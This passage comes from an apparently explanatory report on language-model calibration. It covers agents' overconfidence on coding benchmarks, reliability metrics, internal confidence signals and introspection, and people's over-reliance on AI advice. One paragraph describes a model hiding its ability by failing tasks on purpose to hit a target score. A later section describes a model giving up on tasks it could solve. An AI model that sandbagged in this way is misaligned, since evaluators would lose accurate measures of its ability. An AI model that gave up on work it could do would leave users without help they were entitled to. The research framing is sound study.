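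The cut-offs also implied that the models were risk-averse. If a model with no money so far is indifferent between accepting and declining at 80% confidence, then 0.8 times the value of winning a dollar equals 0.2 times the cost of losing one, so it weights the loss four times as heavily as the gain. A cut-off this high also explains how a small fall in confidence could produce a large fall in acceptances. If many of a model's estimates lie between 80% and 90%, lowering them all by 10 points puts them below the cut-off.

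The finding is narrower than the word "rational" suggests. Each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, so it could refer to the estimate when it decided. The stakes also never changed. In experiments that varied the penalty for a wrong answer, models barely adjusted how often they answered. These results are compatible, because a model can apply a consistent cut-off but fail to change it when the penalty rises. The researchers also checked that each model's implied value of money rose with the amount, but any cut-offs strictly between 0% and 100% would pass that check.

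Overconfidence would also hinder a model that tried to hide its ability. If it aimed to score 50% on a test, it would attempt half the tasks, choosing ones it expected to solve, and fail the rest on purpose. It would then fail some of the tasks it attempted and score below 50%. Barkan and colleagues think that for the models they tested, the shortfall would be large enough for evaluators to notice.

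### Judging finished work

An agent's success should be easier to predict once a person or another agent can inspect its work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read the project's files, without being able to run any tests, and estimated the chance that the first had succeeded.

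The second agent made some estimates before the first agent started work, when it could see only the request and the existing code. It made others after the work was finished, when it could also see the patch, the set of changes the first agent had made. In a variant of this later review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
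|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The ordinary reviews were too optimistic by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Always estimating 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and none of the nine combinations of model and method in the table did better. The best, Claude's bug-finding reviews, scored 0.26.

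To test whether the models were overconfident because they favoured their own work, the researchers also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

### Why less information might help

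For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch anchors the reviewer. An agent with a patch can check whether the code looks sensible instead of working out what makes the task difficult, as it would have to without one. Wrong patches from a strong model usually look sensible, so this check can miss failures.

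The evidence for this is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. If the timing made no difference, all three would still fall in this direction about one time in eight. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. Still, seeing the finished work gave these models no clear advantage in judging it.

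The bug-finding instruction was meant to counter the anchoring. In one task, search results on Open Library, an online book catalogue, left out an identifier for books from the digital archive Project Runeberg. The agent's patch added the identifier to the fields that the search fetches by default. An ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the code treated other providers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer also checked the function that assembles the response and saw that it left out the new field, so the identifier would be fetched but not returned. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed.

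Bug-finding reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, depending on the model. The share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. Bug-finding reviews also cost more, at $0.52 each compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews, and they did not always work. For another failed patch, the estimated chance of success was 92% in the ordinary review and 85% in the bug-finding review.

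The instruction also made the models agree less often, but they were right more often when they did agree. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A user who took the three models' agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled.

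### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Developers can also correct overconfidence with arithmetic. If a model has solved only 35% of the tasks it gave a 73% chance of solving, a program can lower its future 73% estimates to 35%. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each estimate into an expected success rate. If higher estimates go with higher success rates, the curve rises throughout, so the tasks stay in the same order and AUROC does not change.

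When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the reviews' expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Bug-finding reduced it only to 0.30. But the rescaled reviews were still barely better than chance at picking out the successes. Replacing every estimate with 35% would also have made them perfectly calibrated, like System A in the earlier invented example, but would not have helped a customer identify which patches worked.

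This can show whether the bug-finding reviews added information or only lowered the estimates. For GPT, the estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, which is close to subtracting a constant, and AUROC did not improve. For Claude, they fell by 8 points on successful patches and 16 on failed ones, and for Gemini by 5 and 18. Rescaling could not have produced those differences, because the reviewer had to detect something about particular patches. But the differences are suggestive at best, with p-values of 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini.

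Combining the estimates can also make them more useful. Taking the higher of the estimates before and after the work gave GPT an AUROC of 0.68, better than any single method, but an ECE of 0.44. Taking the lower of the two improved the ECE to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. A developer with records of past results should probably use the higher estimate, because it ranks tasks better and its calibration can be corrected later by rescaling. The correction works only while the tasks stay similar. For example, a curve fitted to SWE-bench Pro would make estimates far too low for easy tasks.

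### Growing confident or getting cold feet

An agent's forecasts during a task could save time and money if a fall in confidence meant that the task was going wrong. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of faults in real software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (single actions such as running a command), and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The prompt stated that the models were being tested on these estimates, not on their success at the tasks.

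Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models tested, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which helped to tell the two apart. Confidence on the failed tasks then caught up, and AUROC, a measure of how well the estimates separated the two groups, fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models became somewhat better at separating them again when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

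Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others. By contrast, reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, the test about ages at death, where a model could work out the right confidence from public life tables. No such table exists for a model's own success at repairing software.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They had an agent assess each run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. They call this "cold feet". Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Stopping every run with an estimate below 20% would have cut off about the same share of successful runs as of failed ones.

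The two studies used different Claude models, which may explain part of the contrast. They also used different tasks and very different prompts. Frontier models fail most of SWE-bench Pro, so a long run gives them more signs of trouble to react to. Barkan and colleagues repeatedly asked the working model about its own progress. Kaddour and colleagues gave a partial record to a separate agent and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which unfinished work often shows.

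The prompt probably matters a good deal. Opus 4.5's confidence was 17% with three quarters of the work done and 61% when it reviewed the finished patches, and the last quarter of the work seems unlikely to explain such a jump. Settling the question would require running the same model on the same tasks with both prompts. In both studies, Claude models were worse at separating successes from failures late in the work than early on, so an observer could learn little about the outcome from whether their confidence rose or fell.

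### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two kinds of agent work other than software repair. The first was answering 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These questions can require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. The second was serving simulated airline customers in τ-bench, for example by changing a booking under the company's rules. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The agents did every task five times and rated their confidence afterwards from 0 to 100.

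The study divides reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
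- Predictability is how well its confidence matches its results, measured by calibration, AUROC and the Brier score.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm this does, and would cover cases such as an agent deleting a company's live database.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

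Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models generally did best. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These models had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not at picking out the tasks they would get wrong.

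Agents with high success rates were not always good at telling their successes from their failures. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from the two benchmarks, the most accurate of the 15 agents is right 80% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.54, barely above chance and the same as that of an agent that is right only 28% of the time. The agent with the best overall reliability is right 75% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.75. It may well be the better choice for a user who can check only some of the work.

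Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, was more confident on average when it failed τ-bench tasks than when it succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.42, according to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.27. GPT-5.5, released about four months later, has an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.11 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its AUROC seems to conflict with the paper's remark that only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could usefully sort their τ-bench results by confidence. With just 26 tasks, though, a few different outcomes could noticeably change these scores.

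The fall in GPT's calibration error may not reflect better self-assessment. GPT-5.2 got 60.3% of the tasks right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87.5%. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% right, so if it had stated the same average confidence, its calibration error would have been 0.08. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated just by succeeding more often, and it would look overconfident again on harder tasks. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improvement, because higher accuracy alone does not produce it.

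### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty grading can also make a model look overconfident, because its justified confidence counts against it when the answer key marks a correct solution wrong. Princeton tested GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on both versions of τ-bench. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62 on all 50 tasks. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.19 and 0.75 on only the 26 sound tasks. Much of the model's apparent misjudgement disappeared without the faulty tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder.

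Benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro probably reject some correct patches, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap that Kaddour and colleagues found between predicted and actual success. In its reviews, GPT gave its patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% passed. To account for that difference, the tests would have had to wrongly reject 38 of every 65 failed patches. For Gemini, they would have had to wrongly reject 55 of every 78.

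### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again, and rewording a request reduces many models' accuracy more than a broken tool does.

In the first version of the Princeton researchers' measurements, the consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers, either in a file they could access or in copies online. The final version corrects both faults, and the researchers report that the general trend still held.

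It is harder to say how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two scales aren't comparable. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent, so it had little room to rise. The more useful finding is that two other parts of the score, consistency of outcomes and discrimination, have stayed low.

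In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Reliability has improved slowly relative to accuracy, but its progress may not be slow in absolute terms, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will follow such a line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. To the objection that unpredictable failures hardly matter once they are rare enough, they reply that unsupervised work with high stakes requires an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

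These results all come from models that are no longer the strongest. The newest model in the Princeton study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study doesn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4. The trend so far suggests that later models will be better calibrated on tasks like these, partly because they solve more of them. It gives less reason to expect that they will be able to tell which of their own attempts have failed.

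### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Part of the difficulty may come from the question models are asked. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and translation. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales taken from psychology. Three were about competence: how much effort the task took, how well the model understood it, and how able it was to do it. The other three, about feelings and motives such as how pleasant the task was, predicted little.

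Ratings of low effort and high ability usually predicted a correct answer better than ratings of high confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best scale for each model had an AUROC that was on average about 7 points higher than confidence for commercial models and 9 points higher for open ones. These averages slightly overstate the new scales' advantage, because the best of seven ratings can never be worse than confidence, which is one of the seven. Still, effort was most often the best scale, and it was also less optimistic than confidence. It worked best on tasks that needed reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly needed recall, which makes sense because a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

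It is unclear why ratings of effort should predict errors better than statements of confidence. Training rewards answers that sound sure, which may have inflated statements of confidence but not ratings of effort, though the study does not test this. Effort still predicted errors after the researchers controlled for answer length, so the ratings were not just a proxy for length. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating reflects the model as well as the task.

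The researchers then asked six models to think about these scales before answering, with the option to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered, rising to 35% if it first considered its confidence and 39% if it considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 52% to 53% whatever the instruction because it rarely abstained, even though its ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used only single exchanges, so they did not test whether a rating of effort would reveal that an agent's hour of work had gone wrong.

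## Studies of internal signals and introspection

When a model gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, it may have no internal signal that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In the first case, the developer has to improve the model's ability to detect its own likely errors, while in the second, the developer has to make the model's stated confidence reflect the signal it already has. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing stated confidence alone, so they also study the models' internal workings.

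### Four ways to look for a signal

Token probabilities are the easiest signal to read. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The early tests of GPT-4 used these probabilities for multiple-choice options. In a long answer, the model may be uncertain at any of several hundred tokens, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine the probabilities.

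Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure agreement, the share of responses that give the most common answer. Agreement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. As temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. So 60% agreement does not mean a 60% chance of being right, and the model's stated confidence did not reflect the growing disagreement among its answers.

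The third method reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers collect thousands of answers, mark each as right or wrong, and train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict the mark:

estimated chance of being right = S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are activations, and S converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but does not change the model.

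These three methods find only correlations. To test for a cause, researchers alter the activations, a technique called steering. They might subtract the average activations on low-confidence answers from those on high-confidence answers, then add the difference to the model's activations as it works on a new question. If its behaviour changes, that pattern of activations can influence what it does.

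### Classifiers against stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues compared classifiers with stated confidence on forecasting questions. Besides Eternis-Forecaster, they used two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, classifier | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
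| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the classifier was better calibrated than the stated figures but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Rescaling those figures might have improved calibration as much. The GLM results are better evidence of unreported information, though some of the classifier's advantage could have come from reasoning text that had already given an answer or a probability. Excluding runs with such text, the classifier's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

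The gap can be wider in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The AUROC of their stated confidence is close to chance, while classifiers reach 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

However, a classifier may succeed only because it recognises hard questions. For Eternis-Forecaster, classifiers that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Overall, a model's own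 activations gave no clear advantage.

In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, the models mostly got the same questions right (about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on mathematics), so a signal about one model's success also predicted another's. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations were about 5% better than another model's at predicting its success on facts, and no better on mathematics. The classifiers therefore relied mostly on information about the question that another model could also supply. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has stored in memory.

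### The "cannot answer" pathway

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a more specific signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's computation with features, each active for a recognisable idea, and mapped how the features strengthen or suppress one another. They then checked the map by turning features up or down.

One example was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. When given a sentence about his sport to complete as plain text, Haiku wrote "pickleball". As an assistant, it replied that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features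 in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The same pathway can produce false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for one by the less famous Josh Batson, it answered that it didn't know. For Karpathy, the features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them could restore the refusal. The familiar name was apparently enough to trigger an answer, even without knowledge of his papers. Invented answers would then be most likely about people and subjects that the model has encountered often enough to recognise but too rarely to describe correctly.

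*Do I Know This Entity?* used another method and found similar signals for known and unknown people and films. Altering these signals made models refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. The evidence that such signals affect answers is therefore fairly good. The account of Haiku is less complete because it rests on a few worked examples. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not reliably make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the changes that did work were often much larger than the features' normal activity.

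### What stated confidence measures

If models use an internal sense of confidence, changing it should change how often they abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with factual multiple-choice questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

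It is unsurprising that steering had some effect on abstention, because the researchers found the steering direction using a measure that included willingness to answer. They ranked questions by the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The small change in accuracy also suggests that willingness to answer was only weakly related to being right. GPT-4o behaved similarly without steering. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When allowed to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

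A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), may explain this. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, and were told only afterwards that they could withdraw their answers. On average across models, question sets and prompts, stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.16 higher).

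That gap alone proves little, because if a model withdraws every answer it rates below some cut-off, its ratings will predict withdrawals perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted withdrawals (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4, a classifier applied to the activations just after the answer predicted later withdrawal with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66.

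A stated 90% may thus be closer to a commitment to the answer than an estimate of its chance of being right. In the models without long reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. This advantage disappeared for reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of the final token captures little of the doubt in a long chain of reasoning.

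### Injected concepts

For a model to introspect, its report would have to depend on the internal state it describes; a readable signal would not be enough. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic by adding a pattern that represents a concept, such as "ocean", to a model's activations. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

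Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the most effective layer and strength. To count as a success, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general increase in agreement does not explain its reports. In another control, Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%, so the model was not claiming an injection just to mention the concept.

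In one kind of failure, the model denied any injection even though the concept plainly affected its reply. When injected with "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent its descriptions of how an injection felt.

Other researchers question what these successes mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classed these trials as injections too. They still couldn't tell the two apart when prompt manipulation was offered as a separate answer, so they may be detecting only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly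 found that large open models could detect an injection but couldn't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey used, so their results weaken the case that its success reflects introspection but don't show that it fails in the same way.

Models can be trained to report their internal signals. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts it had not been trained on. But a model can give a correct report without using the signal it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained in the ordinary way to report an internal signal could learn to do this. The fix was to alter the signal during training so that only a report based on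 it would be correct.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain what a similar ability would involve in a language model. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested models for this ability by training two of them on the same facts about how one of them behaves. If the model they describe then predicts its own behaviour on new questions better than the other model does, it must be using something besides the training data.

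Researchers asked models to predict small properties of their own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. Before training, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match. The advantage in self-prediction did not extend to longer outputs such as stories.

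Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the two results side by side. Song's group asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes any advantage largely to similarity between models.

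The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Binder's group trained models to predict themselves and asked about specific outputs, while Song's group compared judgements with probabilities that a model never sees as text. Training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter each model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Two papers also weaken an earlier claim that a model could detect its own temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that such answers follow the style of the generated text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

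Even if Binder's group were clearly right about introspection, that would not show that models can tell when their answers are wrong. The group suggests that a model may predict a property of its answer by computing the answer internally and then identifying the property. A model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could use this method to predict that its answer will start with S without detecting the error.

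### Underclaiming and outdated self-descriptions

Much of what a model has read about AI describes earlier and weaker systems, so it may deny abilities it has or give up on work it could do. In an informal experiment on a web forum, Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself less than a 0.5% chance of multiplying numbers of eight or more digits by hand. It solved four of twelve problems and gave up on the rest. When prompts encouraged it, demanded full effort and required two methods of calculation, it solved all twelve, the largest with 14 digits in each number.

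The experiment shows that a model's first refusal is a poor indicator of what it can do, but it doesn't show why. The prompts changed several things at once, the author discarded an outlying run, and the low estimates were roughly right about what the model would do without the extra instructions.

Better-controlled evidence comes from experiments that inject concepts into models. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better, though some of these also reported injections that had not happened. In another group's replication, giving a model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This fits the idea that a model's mistaken description of itself can hide an ability. But the task is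 unusual, and neither experiment changed the material about AI in the models' training data. A direct test would train otherwise identical models, some on current accounts of AI and others on outdated ones, then compare each model's reported abilities with its actual ones.

There is little sign that agents underclaim more often than they overclaim. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, they were mostly overconfident. Underclaiming is easier to miss, though, because a user who accepts a refusal never sees the answer the model could have given.

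### From a readable signal to a warning

A classifier can extract information from a model that does not affect the model's behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that detect when a model is working from corrupted input. Such a classifier may detect the corruption correctly and still not predict what the model will do. In the same paper, the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible.

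In the forecasting experiments, a researcher with access to the model's activations could usually detect influences that a user reading its written reasoning would miss. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the prompts given to Eternis-Forecaster. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of them the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the estimate from the classifier, which reads the activations, moved in the same direction as the forecast.

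Users of commercial models rarely have that access. Like other corrections based on past results, a classifier can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar work. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the Eternis classifier's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140, though the error for stated confidence was higher, at 0.178. A classifier would protect people only if the developer tested it on the work in question and either showed users its estimate or had the system act on it.

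## Controlled experiments with people who use AI advice

A model's false answer does little damage if the reader rejects it. To measure how often people reject false answers, researchers randomly assign participants to work alone or to consult an AI whose reliability on the task the researchers already know, then compare the results. Random assignment makes this a cleaner measure of automation bias than workplace records. But because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, the experiments don't show how many errors people encounter in ordinary use.

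### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

In most such experiments, participants have to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people choose to answer at all. The 3,132 participants each saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun.

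The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would nearly always be wrong. If the model had usually been right, people would have had good reason to rely on it, and the experiments couldn't have distinguished that from overreliance.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

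The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. In the first of these experiments, the rule was explained only at the start. In the second, it was also repeated beside every question. The third repeated it too, but showed the AI's answer whether or not the participant wanted it.

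| Experiment | AI | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes | Right, no stakes | Right, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rule explained once | Yes | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule beside every question | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Rule beside every question | Yes | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
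| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When there were no stakes, wrong answers had no penalty, just as in the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. People who had any answer might as well give it, so saying "I don't know" less often was not in itself a mistake.

The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, because many people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Averaged over the three experiments, people without stakes got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Two of the 18 recorded AI answers named a colour that the answer key accepts, so someone who copied every recorded answer would have scored about 11%. The groups with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

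Only the experiment that explained the rule a single time included confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI access raised the average rating from 29.6 to 75.9 without stakes, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with them. If the ratings are treated as estimated chances of being right, people in the no-stakes condition were overconfident by about 2 percentage points without AI and about 66 with it.

Rewards and penalties helped somewhat. When the rule appeared beside every question, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that AI access would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but none of the three experiments showed this. Stakes made people decline a little more often with or without AI, but those with AI declined far less than those without it.

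They also did badly under the payment rule, where declining every question would have cost nothing. In the experiment with constant reminders, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and about 32% wrong, and lost an average of 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of 36 cents.

Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People who had AI advice and faced stakes rated their confidence at about 74 on average, so answering made sense by their own estimates. Like the models that Barkan and colleagues offered programming contracts, they made reasonable decisions based on estimates that were much too high.

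These results do not show how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the questions to make one model fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle, but often answered the others correctly. The stakes were also very small, and the researchers did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere.

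### Advice that is right half the time

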